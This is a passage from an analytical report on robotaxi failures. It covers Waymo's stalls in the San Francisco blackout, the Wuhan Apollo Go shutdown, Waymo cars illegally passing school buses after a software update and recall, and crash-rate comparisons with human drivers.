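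Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, told a city hearing in March that the cars were encountering more dark traffic lights by the evening, The Voice of San Francisco reported. Nightfall may also have contributed, though Waymo hasn't confirmed this. In late December the sun sets in San Francisco just before 5 p.m., and an unlit traffic light is hard to see on an unlit street, so the software may have detected the lights with lower confidence.

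The streets didn't clear at once when Waymo suspended the service, because it let passengers finish their trips and the cars then had to park or return to a depot through the same dark junctions. The city received most of its reports about stuck robotaxis between 6 and 8 p.m. Mayor Lurie was texting locations to Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). At 8:24 p.m. she replied that all of them were clear.

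### How many cars stopped, and for how long

Between noon and 11 p.m., Waymo counted 829 of its cars in the affected area and 1,593 stops. The commission defines a stop as a period of at least two minutes in which the car can't proceed without outside help. Waymo wrote that some of these stops were unrelated to the dark traffic lights, because the count includes cars held up by traffic or by other drivers' behaviour.

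News and official summaries have misreported these numbers. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, nearly twice as many as were there. It also counted at least 63 cases in which somebody had to retrieve a car manually. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reported these as 63 cars stopped in intersections, but Waymo's figure for retrievals includes cars parked out of the way. In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself.

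That percentage is a poor measure of the harm, because it counts a two-minute stop the same as a 40-minute one. Waymo initially treated even the number of stops as confidential, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It released the number three weeks later. At the March hearing, its representatives declined to say how long the cars had obstructed traffic.

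*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) identifies 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A disabled Waymo held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building, and a third stood in front of the substation where the outage began. In seven of the incidents, a Waymo blocked public transport, delaying one bus or tram by 41 minutes. The agency believes the true numbers are higher because its staff were too busy with more urgent work to report every incident.

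Dispatchers also struggled to reach the company. They called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times, for a total of more than two and a half hours, and one dispatcher spent most of a 53-minute call on hold. Emergency calls from the public were already about 40% above the daily average. Dispatchers had had similar trouble during an emergency in June 2025, when they spent 38 minutes on five calls to the hotline and got no effective response until the mayor sent a text.

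A cautious policy explains most of this. Waymo had programmed the cars to wait for an answer, and wrongly assumed that one would always come quickly. The cars generally recognised the dark traffic lights and had a correct rule for crossing them, so we don't need a perception gap or a lack of common sense to explain why they stopped.

### How the queue builds up

Axios reports in *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) that about 70 remote assistance agents serve Waymo's whole fleet, but that none of the seven companies that replied to Senator Markey disclosed how often such staff step in. Without those figures, an example has to use invented numbers.

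Suppose 800 cars each reach a dark traffic light every three minutes, and half of these encounters lead to a request for help. About 133 requests arrive each minute. If 40 agents each take 30 seconds per request, they clear 80 a minute, so the queue at first grows by about 53 a minute.

The queue can't keep growing at that rate, because a waiting car makes no new requests. As more cars stop, fewer are left to reach the next dark traffic light. The numbers settle when 480 cars are still moving, which make exactly 80 requests a minute. The other 320 are stopped at junctions, each waiting about four minutes for an answer.

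| Share of encounters that raise a request | Agents | Requests a minute at first | Most they can answer a minute | Cars waiting once the numbers settle | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 27 | 80 | 13 | 30 seconds |
| 50% | 40 | 133 | 80 | 320 | 4 minutes |
| 100% | 40 | 267 | 80 | 560 | 7 minutes |
| 50% | 80 | 133 | 160 | 62 | 30 seconds |

In this example, hardly any queue forms until about 30% of encounters lead to a request. Above that, the number of stranded cars climbs steeply. A company could therefore run such a system for years, and through several small power cuts, without any sign that it was close to failing. Waymo wrote that its checks had worked well in smaller outages.

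The example exaggerates how often the cars met dark lights. At 267 encounters a minute, the fleet would have met 7,000 in under half an hour, whereas Waymo's cars crossed that many over a whole day. So the number of dark lights alone probably wasn't enough to overwhelm the staff. Either the requests bunched together or each answer took much longer than 30 seconds, which is plausible for someone judging a dark, gridlocked junction through a car's cameras. If each answer took four minutes, 40 agents would clear only ten requests a minute. The agents may also have been busy with cars in other cities.

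The way Waymo handled the queue may have made it worse. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, who studies the law of automated driving, speculated that a company without a good system for sorting and assigning requests could suffer delays that grow well beyond what the staff shortage alone would cause. He had noticed that some of the stuck robotaxis were blocking others. If an agent clears the second car in a line, it still can't move while the first is waiting. And if a request is several minutes old when an agent opens it, the scene may have changed enough that the car needs to send another. SFCTA reported that Waymo has since created a triage system for operational problems, which suggests that Smith was at least partly right.

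Smith also said that a car is arguably level 3, not level 4, if it pauses in a live traffic lane to wait for advice where a human driver wouldn't. Under the industry's standard classification, a level 4 system must reach a minimal risk condition without human help, while a level 3 system may rely on a person to take over. He wants the standard to set minimum requirements for an acceptable stopped state. That would have been useful here, because a car in the middle of a dark junction is stable and stopped but not at low risk.

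### Did the cars lose their connection?

CBS News explained the outage differently, reporting that the mobile network had failed and the cars had lost contact with Waymo. Billy Riggs, the San Francisco professor who commented on the freeway closures, told CBS that the cars could have pulled over without a connection, and blamed regulators for requiring one.

Waymo's filing doesn't support the explanation that the network failed. Waymo recorded a surge in requests to its agents, and cars with no connection couldn't have sent any. Some cars may well have had a poor signal, which would have delayed the agents' answers. But Waymo set up the confirmation checks, and the cars would have waited for them even on a perfect network.

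### What Waymo changed

Waymo's main fix was to give the cars more context. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, which makes a dark traffic light there much less surprising. Jain told the hearing that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). In the queue example, this would move the fleet from the second row of the table to the first row or better. Waymo also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark lights, so its staff can react before the queue gets long.

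This fix is sensible for a power cut, but it removes a human check when junctions are unusually confusing. During the San Francisco outage, police directed traffic by hand. A car that no longer requests help has to recognize and follow an officer's signals on its own, and the crash in Austin in May 2026 showed that Waymo's software couldn't always do that. Nothing suggests that the outage fix contributed to that crash.

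The fix won't help much in other kinds of disaster. After an earthquake, the cars might request help with rubble, closed bridges and crowds in the road, and a blackout marker would not resolve any of those requests. In *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), a Reuters article republished by Cyprus Mail, Philip Koopman said regulators should now demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, called for rules that guarantee backup remote staff in a catastrophe. More staff would help with any kind of request, as the last row of the table shows, but a company would have to pay people who are idle nearly all the time.

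### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Three months later, at around 9 p.m. on 31 March, police in Wuhan, China, began receiving reports that Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis had stopped in the road, some of them in the middle lanes of elevated ring roads. A traffic officer put the number at 100 or more, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. It was the first reported mass shutdown of robotaxis in China.

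The passengers were worse off than those in San Francisco because traffic was passing on both sides. One passenger's screen showed a message saying that the driving system had malfunctioned and staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). The passenger pressed the SOS button, was told help was on its way, and eventually got out alone. Others stayed inside, reportedly for up to two hours, because getting out meant stepping into fast traffic.

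Police attributed the stoppage to an unspecified "system malfunction" and reported no injuries. EVMagz reported that Apollo Go's customer service staff mentioned network abnormalities, but Baidu had not issued an official explanation. TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) cited analysts who suspected that a fault in the link to Baidu's servers or a flaw in the software had triggered a "safe stop". A commentary on the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), stated as fact that the cars had lost their link to the cloud, but gave no source.

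A lost connection is still the best guess for why the Wuhan cars stopped. They seem to have stopped within a short time of one another and stayed put until people arrived, whereas in San Francisco the cars stopped one by one as the queue lengthened, and nearly all of them later drove on. The Wuhan pattern is consistent with many cars losing a signal at once, although a bad software update could also produce it. It is less clear why other cars kept going. Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* put the Wuhan fleet at more than 1,000, so perhaps a tenth of it stopped. The rest may have been parked, or connected through a different server.

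If the link did fail, the cars' response was a design choice. A robotaxi can detect lane markings without a server, and one on a ring road could have driven slowly to the next exit. China's regulators seem to agree. According to a commentary on 凤凰网, a draft compulsory national standard finished in June 2026 requires a driving system to respond reasonably using its onboard software when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. The same commentary reported that most of the Wuhan cars were still parked under covers on 9 July.

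### The Presidio, 4 July 2026

After the Independence Day fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic around the Presidio, a large park at the bridge's southern end. Popa (2026) reported in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that several ran out of battery and had to be towed. One resident spent two hours in the jam, and people got out of their cars to shout at the empty robotaxis.

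Waymo said congestion had disrupted its operations, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*, an incident register that relied on press reports. This is probably true, since human drivers were stuck too and a robotaxi in a solid jam can't do much better than the car in front of it. But congestion may not be the full explanation, because a car with a flat battery stays in the lane after the jam clears.

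Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, blamed idling for the flat batteries. Idling is unlikely to be the whole cause. A stationary robotaxi keeps its computers, sensors and air conditioning running, but even if these drew 5 kilowatts, two hours would use 10 kilowatt-hours, about a ninth of a new Jaguar I-PACE battery's capacity. The cars that went flat had probably arrived with little charge left, or been stuck for much longer than two hours. If they arrived with little charge, Waymo could have prevented the problem by keeping cars with low batteries away from the fireworks, which were scheduled in advance.

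*Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reported that Lurie raised the jam with state officials. It was at least the third time he had to address the problem of Waymo's stranded cars himself.

The three events look alike in videos but call for different remedies.

| Event | What stopped the cars | What kept them there | What the operator confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, December 2025 | Waiting for confirmation at dark lights | Slow answers, and other stopped cars | A backlog of requests |
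| Wuhan, March 2026 | Probably a lost connection | No staff on the scene | Nothing officially |
| Presidio, July 2026 | A traffic jam | Flat batteries, for several cars | Congestion |

Stationary robotaxis were common in San Francisco long before any of these incidents, according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. But the city's counts from when Cruise operated there don't show how many cars stopped at the same time.

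### Going round in circles

Unlike a car that stops, a car that circles has software that keeps finding a next move. The most likely cause is a planner that picks the best next step from the current scene and keeps no record of what it has already tried.

Suppose a car park has two exits, one 50 metres away and the other 200 metres away, and there is a chain across the nearer one. The car drives to the nearer exit, detects the chain and turns away. Once the chain is out of view, the planner goes back to the stored map, which still shows that exit as open and closer. The car returns to it and repeats the loop until the battery runs out. Each decision is reasonable on its own, so the fault is hard to find by checking decisions one at a time.

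Recording the failures breaks the loop. If the planner adds 100 metres to an exit's distance after each failed attempt, the near exit counts as 250 metres away after two attempts, and the car tries the other exit. The developer then has to decide how long the penalty lasts, because somebody may take down the chain blocking the near exit. Deciding how long to store police signals is much the same problem. Remote assistance can also end a loop, but a car that always has a next step may never request it.

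A passenger's account can't confirm this explanation. When a Waymo kept pulling over during San Francisco's November flood, its planner may have been repeating itself, or the car may have met a different puddle each time. To find out which happened, an engineer would check the log for repeats of the same place and the same rejected path.

Two robotaxis can also block each other. If both wait, neither moves, and if both then edge forward at the same moment, both stop again. People who meet in a narrow corridor do this too, but one of them soon steps aside. Two robotaxis running the same software may keep making the same choice at the same time. Computer networks had this problem decades ago, when two machines kept transmitting at once, and engineers solved it by making each machine wait for a random interval before trying again.

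Three Waymo cars got into a standoff on a residential street in San Francisco in early December 2025. Two empty cars touched at low speed while making "a multi-point turn on a congested dead-end street", Waymo confirmed in a statement quoted in California Insider's *Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stopped, Blocked Roads During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). They stopped, a third couldn't get past, and roadside staff drove the first two back to the depot. Staying still after a collision is a sound policy, as the Cruise crash of 2023 showed, but Waymo didn't explain why its two cars had failed to keep clear of each other.

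### Why the cars fail together

Human drivers mostly make different mistakes at different times. If 800 drivers each have a 1% chance of freezing at a junction on a given evening, and their errors are independent, about eight will freeze on a typical evening, and more than 20 will do so less than once in 10,000 evenings. If 800 robotaxis have the same 1% chance, but one flaw in their shared software decides the outcome for all of them, all 800 will freeze on one evening in 100, on average, and none will on the others. The average is still eight per evening, which a city could easily tow, but it can't tow all 800 at once.

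Errors in real robotaxi fleets are only partly correlated. In San Francisco, cars with identical software crossed thousands of junctions where the traffic lights were out without trouble, because no two junctions looked quite the same. Human errors are also partly correlated. Drivers crash together in fog, and they helped to jam San Francisco's streets that evening. But drivers differ in nerve and experience, so a few work out how to get through a junction without working lights and others follow them.

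The Waymo cars shared one pool of agents as well as the same software, so a simple request from one car waited behind hundreds of others. The emergency hotline also slowed down, which left dispatchers on hold when they had the most cars to report. In Wuhan, the shared dependency was probably a server or a network. Failures like these could stop a fleet even if its driving software were flawless.

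"If you have thousands of robotaxis that stop, you have a problem," Koopman told Mexico Business News. San Francisco had 829 robotaxis in the outage area, and several more companies plan to operate in the city. The city's transport agency has asked California to make all operators test their emergency plans with local crews, and to demand more of them as their fleets grow.

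## Why did robotaxis keep passing stopped school buses after a recall?

When a whole fleet runs the same software, one update can change how every car drives. In autumn 2025, an update led Waymo's cars to drive past stopped school buses, and some kept doing it after Waymo had installed a fix and filed a recall.

While a stopped school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop sign, drivers in every US state must stop and wait. The rule exists because children may step out from in front of the bus, where drivers can't see them. NHTSA told FOX 7 Austin that other vehicles struck and killed 36 children near school buses between 2014 and 2023 (*Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*). Stopped school buses are common, and the rule should be easier for an ADS to follow than an officer's hand signal because the bus shows when drivers no longer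 have to stop.

### How an update changed what the cars did

Waymo filed recall 25E084 with NHTSA on 10 December 2025, covering 3,067 vehicles. It left the cause field blank, as it did in its flood and freeway reports, but this time it explained the cause in the defect description.

The feature that stops Waymo's cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles had been in the software for some time without causing the problem. A release dated 20 August 2025, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the ADS predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the ADS sometimes determined that a car yielding to a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to get out of the way while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

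That makes it a priority error, but the ranking of goals probably existed before August and did no harm while the ADS rarely classified itself as blocking a stopped school bus. The new predictions caused it to do so more often.

Suppose the software tells a car to clear the way whenever the estimated chance that the car is blocking a priority vehicle is above 50%. The old prediction model puts that chance at 20% for a stopped school bus, so the car waits. Engineers then train a new model that is better at predicting when buses are about to pull away, and it puts the chance at 60% for the same bus. The new model may be more accurate across all traffic and so pass every test of its predictions. But the car now drives past the stopped school bus, even though nobody changed the rule about priority vehicles. These numbers are invented because Waymo hasn't published its own.

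Engineers call this a regression: a new version of software breaks something that worked in the old one. Learned systems are especially prone to this because retraining a model can shift its output in situations that the engineers weren't trying to change, and other parts of the software rely on that output. The usual defence is to run each new version through a large library of recorded and simulated scenes before releasing it. That works only if the library contains the right scenes and the test checks for the right mistake. A test for collisions would have passed these cars, because none of them hit anything. The time of year may also have hidden the problem, since Waymo presumably prepared the release over the summer, when few school buses run, and its most recent driving would have included few examples.

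The first event Waymo linked to the defect was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then carried on. Waymo found it through its own monitoring. In October its engineers looked into a rise in such events and traced it to the new predictions. On 30 October a safety committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next scheduled release, and all the cars had it by 17 November. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect, the last of them for an event on 14 November.

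The fix changed the ranking so that avoiding an obstruction no longer takes precedence over staying stopped for a school bus. This was better than only correcting the predictions, because a car with the new ranking should stay stopped even if a later release makes the same wrong prediction. But the ranking helps only when the ADS detects that the bus ahead has its signals on.

### Signs of other causes

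Waymo's engineers were investigating *increased* rates, which implies that their cars had sometimes passed stopped school buses before. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported in *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) that Atlanta's schools had recorded six cases since May, so at least one probably happened before the August release.

The Atlanta case that prompted the federal investigation also seems to have had another cause. NHTSA said the car approached from a side street on the bus's right, stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and along its left side past the stop arm. Waymo said that the bus was partly blocking a driveway and that the car couldn't see the flashing lights or the stop sign, according to *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*. Such a perception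 gap would plausibly explain why the car set off, because the stop arm is on the other side of the bus. It is less convincing as an explanation of why the car kept going, since the lights on the front of the bus should have come into view as the car crossed in front of them.

### Violations after the fix

The best count of violations comes from Austin, where the school district fitted cameras to all 519 of its buses in 2024. A contractor's staff filter the footage, and the district's police decide whether to mail a citation to the vehicle's owner. No bus driver had reported a Waymo. Travis Pickford, the district's assistant police chief, said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* that the police found the violations only when they went back through the video after the Atlanta case.

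By 20 November the district had counted 19 violations. According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, the district's lawyers complained that five of them came after a 5 November letter in which Waymo reported that its updates were in place. Those five are weak evidence against the fix, because Waymo was still installing it until 17 November.

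Later cases are harder to explain away. The district told CBS News that Waymo had received a 20th citation by 1 December (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). More violations followed on 11, 13 and 19 December and on 12 January, bringing the total to 24. Another car passed a bus on a special-needs route on 14 January. Blad (2026) reported in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that Atlanta's count had risen from six to nine by late January.

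Waymo said its cars had shown "material improvement" since the update, but there were too few violations in Austin to tell whether that was true. The cars committed 19 violations in about 13 school weeks before the fix was complete, and about five in the eight weeks after it, of which perhaps five were school weeks. At the old rate, we would expect about seven violations in five school weeks. Even if the fix had done nothing, there would still be a roughly 30% chance of five or fewer.

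In early December, Waymo tested two of its cars with seven school buses from different manufacturers for four hours in the district's parking lot. Waymo described this to The Independent as "collaborative data collection of various light patterns and conditions" (*Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows*). The focus on lights suggests that Waymo suspected its cars weren't detecting them reliably. A flashing lamp is dark for part of every cycle, lamps differ between manufacturers, and low sun can wash them out. If a car fails to detect that the lights are on, changing how its software ranks goals wouldn't fix the problem.

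The district's transportation director, Kris Hafezizadeh, said that two or three more violations followed the test. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate hearing that the company was evaluating each incident and developing fixes, some of which were already in its software, according to The Verge Today's *Waymo school bus austin safety robotaxi* (2026). Waymo was therefore no longer treating the November update as a complete fix.

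### East Oltorf Street, 12 January 2026

One of these later cases is publicly documented in detail because the National Transportation Safety Board is investigating it. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a school bus stopped to pick up children on East Oltorf Street in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. The morning was clear, and the bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way on the undivided road was the first vehicle to stop.

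Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went by while it waited. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past while the bus's arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same.

The car stopped as it should have and did not wrongly classify itself as an obstruction, so the November fix could not have prevented this. It seems the car's software could not identify the signals with confidence, which is a mild perception gap, and it sent a query to a human agent, who gave the wrong answer. The NTSB hasn't explained why. The agent may have had a poor view, looked between flashes, or drawn the wrong conclusion from the other cars driving past.

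The design of the exchange deserves as much attention as the agent's mistake, because one wrong word was enough to release the car, even though Waymo had told Senator Markey that the ADS may reject an agent's advice. A wrong "yes" only makes the car wait longer than it needs to, while a wrong "no" lets it drive past children who are boarding a bus. A more careful design might require a second agent to confirm a "no", or keep the car waiting until the ADS detects that the arms have folded back. Robotaxis would then occasionally get stuck behind a broken-down bus.

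The NTSB is also investigating a case from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026). Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected a final report to take 12 to 24 months.

### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query examines whether a remedy was adequate. It can lead NHTSA to demand another recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), the agency opened the query mainly because "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. NHTSA kept the total confidential.

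The publicly known cases don't add up to that majority. Austin and Atlanta had recorded about 25 violations by the time the fix was complete, and press reports and the NTSB mention only about ten since. So NHTSA either has many incidents that the public doesn't know about, perhaps from Waymo's own records, or left out many of the earlier ones.

Most of the incidents could also have come after the fix without the cars getting worse, because the defect was widespread for only about nine weeks and the period after the fix lasted almost a year. If cars had passed two buses a week during those nine weeks and one every two weeks for 38 school weeks afterwards, 19 of the 37 incidents would have come after the fix, even though the rate had fallen by three quarters. But if the recall had dealt with every important cause, the violations should have almost stopped.

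Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March, The Straits Times reported. Nobody outside the company has confirmed this. If true, the lack of citations is good evidence of improvement in Austin, where every bus has cameras. About 20 school weeks had passed, and even at half the autumn 2025 rate, the cars would have received more than a dozen citations. It is weaker evidence in places where no camera would have caught a violation. It also suggests that the effective changes came after the recall.

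### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board also looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. In KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school buses* (2025), Peña said the November updates had brought the cars "to a level better than human drivers" in this respect. Waymo hasn't published the rates behind that claim.

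Human drivers also often pass stopped school buses. On East Oltorf Street, five of the six vehicles that passed the bus had human drivers. Austin's school district had issued more than 7,000 citations by mid-January, of which Waymo received 24, or about one in 300. How Waymo compares with other drivers depends on its share of the vehicles that meet a stopped school bus in Austin. If that share is also one in 300, its cars are as bad as everyone else, and if it is one in 1,000, they are about three times worse.

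Pickford told FOX 7 Austin that about 98% of the people who received a citation in the first semester did not get a second one, while Waymo kept getting them. The statistical comparison is unfair to Waymo, because a fleet meets far more school buses than any one driver. But he has a point about learning, since most people seem to change their behaviour after one fine, or at least don't get caught again, whereas a developer has to find each cause and fix it.

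Waymo's other figure, that its cars have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians, doesn't measure whether they stop for school buses. The company's best argument is that the ADS could detect and avoid people while driving past a bus. This does reduce the danger, but a collision in Santa Monica that same January shows its limits. A child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, and by Waymo's account the car detected her at once and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph. It still hit her, causing minor injuries. Waymo estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. That may be right, but a car that stays stopped for a school bus doesn't have to react to a child running out in front of it.

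### What would count as a general fix?

In November 2025, Austin's school district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company could guarantee that they would obey the law. Waymo declined and said its software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo was more cautious the following spring. It told NHTSA that after its cars entered construction zones, it restricted freeway driving until it had identified the causes. The pause the Austin district wanted covered more than eight hours a day, including both rush hours. Waymo would have lost much of its business during that pause, but it would also have avoided nearly all the violations in Austin that winter.

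| Kind of repair | Example | What it would have to show | How it could still fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| New software | The new ranking of November 2025 | Cars stay stopped for buses, lighting and angles of approach that engineers didn't use to develop it, and still do so after later updates. | Another cause produces the same behaviour. |
| Narrower scope of operation | The pause that Austin requested | The limits cover nearly every encounter, in every city. | A car meets a bus on a school trip at midday and passes it. |
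| Change of procedure | A second agent confirms that a bus's signals are off | Agents answer correctly on a normal working day, and cars ask whenever they are unsure. | A car is confident and wrong, so it never asks. |

A narrower scope is the quickest of these to apply and the easiest to check, but like the limits Waymo set after the San Antonio flood, it doesn't change how the car behaves. New software can fix the cause, but proving that it has takes a very large number of encounters.

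Peña said in January that Waymo's cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week. If they meet 2,000 buses a week and illegally pass two, they fail once in every 1,000 encounters. At that rate, two cars that each drove up to a bus every two minutes during a four-hour parking lot test would have about a 79% chance of completing all 240 approaches without a mistake. The Austin test could give Waymo useful images of different lights, but a clean result would have been little evidence that the cars were fixed.

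Waymo would need about 300,000 consecutive encounters without a violation to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 100,000. At 2,000 encounters a week, that would take 150 school weeks, or about four school years. Waymo updates its software far more often than that, and an update can undo behaviour that had worked, as the August 2025 release showed. A developer therefore has to rely mostly on simulation and on replaying recorded encounters with each new version.

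To judge the result, outsiders need to know at least how often the cars encounter stopped school buses. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered one, how Waymo tests the cars' behaviour, and when a remote agent may let a car proceed. Waymo's answers would be far more informative than a count of citations, but the public hasn't seen them.

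## How common are these failures, and how do human drivers compare?

As with school buses, a count of blocked ambulances or closed-lane entries means little unless we know how often the cars encounter emergency vehicles or closures. Waymo doesn't publish those figures, so any estimate has to start from how far its cars drive.

### How much Waymo's cars drive

By November 2026 Waymo had 4,488 driverless cars. InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* reports that the company announced in the spring that it was giving 500,000 paid rides a week. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting site, a spokesperson still put the figure at "over half a million" in mid-November. FutureSearch also estimates that the fleet was driving 6 million miles a week by 24 November.

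The mileage figure is second-hand but plausible, since it works out to about 190 miles a day per car, and a taxi that runs day and night could cover that. Waymo's own totals are older and lower. Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million driverless miles through March, and its safety page gives 271.3 million through June. The difference is about 3.9 million miles a week, but these totals cover only five metropolitan areas and exclude newer markets such as Dallas and Houston.

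More than half of those miles were in California, where companies also report to the state every quarter. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) summarises the figures for July to September. Waymo's cars gave 4.08 million rides and drove 33.3 million miles, nearly half of them with no rider on board. They also made 161,824 stops in which remote assistance staff helped, or about one every 200 miles. This rate shows how often the cars have trouble better than any crash figure does, but it counts a car stuck behind a delivery van the same as one at the edge of a fire scene. Over the same three months Waymo reported 201 collisions, including those with only the lightest contact, or about one for every 800 stops that needed help.

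### The crash comparison

Waymo's safety page has the newest comparison with human drivers. The company's researchers compare the crashes that Waymo reports to NHTSA, regardless of fault, with police-reported crashes and miles driven in the same counties.

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
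| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The intervals come from a simple calculation based on the number of Waymo crashes, which treats the human rate as exact. The top row is based on only three Waymo crashes, compared with the roughly 58 that average drivers would have had over the same distance.

Waymo weights the human crash rate toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since crashes are more frequent in dense districts. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because about 32% of them go unreported to the police. This second adjustment doesn't affect the airbag figure, but without it the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

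The comparison covers only surface streets, because Waymo considers its freeway mileage too small to analyse separately. It therefore doesn't show how the cars' crash rate compares with that of human drivers on freeways, where the cars entered closed lanes. For the same reason, Waymo doesn't give a separate figure for deaths. Adie Tomer's claim in March that robotaxis already have a much lower fatality rate went further than Waymo's analysis.

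The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund, carried out an independent check. *Rise of the machines*, a preprint by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), starts with 977 incidents that operators had reported to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. The researchers read the descriptions and removed events that weren't crashes, happened off public roads, or involved a car under human control. Of the rest, they kept only crashes for which they judged that a reasonable person would have called the police. That left 64 crashes for Waymo's driverless cars in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers (95% interval, 60% to 75%).

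The researchers had no stake in Waymo's results, but they relied on Waymo for the mileage and the descriptions. Their judgements were subjective, although they counted doubtful cases as crashes, which biases the results against Waymo. They found no fatal crashes, but human drivers would be expected to have only about one in 50 million miles, so this is almost no evidence about deaths.

In San Francisco, the estimated reduction in crashes depends heavily on the benchmark. IIHS found a reduction of only 35% for crashes of all severities and 76% for injury crashes, while Waymo claims 90% for injury crashes. Waymo used a human injury rate of 6.71 per million miles, more than five times the 1.27 that IIHS used. IIHS took the whole urban area, including quieter suburbs, while Waymo weighted its benchmark towards busy streets and added unreported crashes. Waymo's benchmark is probably closer to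 the conditions its cars drove in. But if we combine Waymo's own higher crash count with the lower IIHS benchmark, its injury rate is still about half the human one.

Some critics accept the results but object to the standard. Streetsblog USA (2026) called the human safety bar "way too low" in a headline. The human average includes drunk, drowsy and distracted drivers, and Teoh and colleagues wrote that beating it doesn't make a robotaxi "safe". Waymo uses a model of a sober driver with eyes on the road when it tests collision avoidance. It hasn't turned this into a crash-rate benchmark because nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover.

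### Why a low crash rate doesn't rule out odd failures

In California, Waymo's collisions fell to 6.0 per million miles in the three months to September 2026, the lowest of the seven quarters for which Hubbard had comparable data. The autumn run of closed-lane entries began the day after that quarter ended, or soon after. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in any of the 11 entries, so the table doesn't count them. It also doesn't count cases where a robotaxi only delays a fire engine.

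Human drivers and robotaxis also fail for different reasons. Drink, tiredness and inattention cause a large share of human crashes and can affect any mile of driving, but a robotaxi avoids them. Its odd failures come from scenes that make up a tiny share of its miles, so it can handle them badly and still have an excellent average safety record.

Caution may contribute to both results, because a car that stops whenever it is unsure will seldom run into anything but will sometimes block an ambulance. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared the types of crash that automated and human-driven vehicles have. In sideswipes between vehicles heading the same way, the automated car was standing still in 65% of cases, compared with 6% for human-driven cars in the same position. In crashes between vehicles crossing each other's paths, the figures were 20% and 0.4%.

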